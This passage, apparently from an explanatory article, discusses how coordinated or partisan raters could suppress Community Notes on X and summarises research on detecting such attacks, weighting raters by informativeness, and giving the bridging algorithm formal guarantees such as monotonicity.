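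Blocking all of one side's notes would take a much larger operation than pushing a single note. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, and 5 percent of them is about 58,000. The number is smaller if only regular raters matter. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) counts 172,780 people with at least 50 ratings, and 5 percent of them is about 8,600. Real partisans who mark down accurate notes about their own side would have the same effect as fake accounts, and contributors already tend to give bad ratings to content they disagree with.

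Truong and colleagues suggested watching for a sudden drop in the number of published notes from one side. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20 to about 1 percent. But the algorithm's estimates of a note's viewpoint also become unreliable under attack, so X would need another way to tell which side a note is on.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* proposes weighting each rater by how informative their ratings are. One test on X's data replaced the real ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 regular raters, so that a third voted by ideology, a third voted at random, and a third always voted "helpful". Their average weight was between 0.46 and 0.63, while honest raters averaged about 1 in the smallest attack. In every test, a random honest rater had a higher weight than a random corrupted one at least 95 percent of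 the time. The corrupted raters didn't coordinate, and accounts with carefully built histories on both sides would probably keep more of their weight.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has tightened its thresholds, but since late 2025 it has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. This can shorten the delay before helpful notes appear, which had averaged 26 hours, but a few false ratings have more influence on a note that has few honest ones.

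*Needs More Ratings* also points out that nobody has worked out formally what bridging guarantees, so researchers learn its weaknesses by attacking it. The paper proposes adding a publication rule to X's existing model, with guarantees stated in advance. The rule draws on monotonicity, a basic requirement in voting theory that an extra vote in favour must never hurt and an extra vote against must never help. X's core formula can break that requirement, as it did when "not helpful" ratings raised a note's score.
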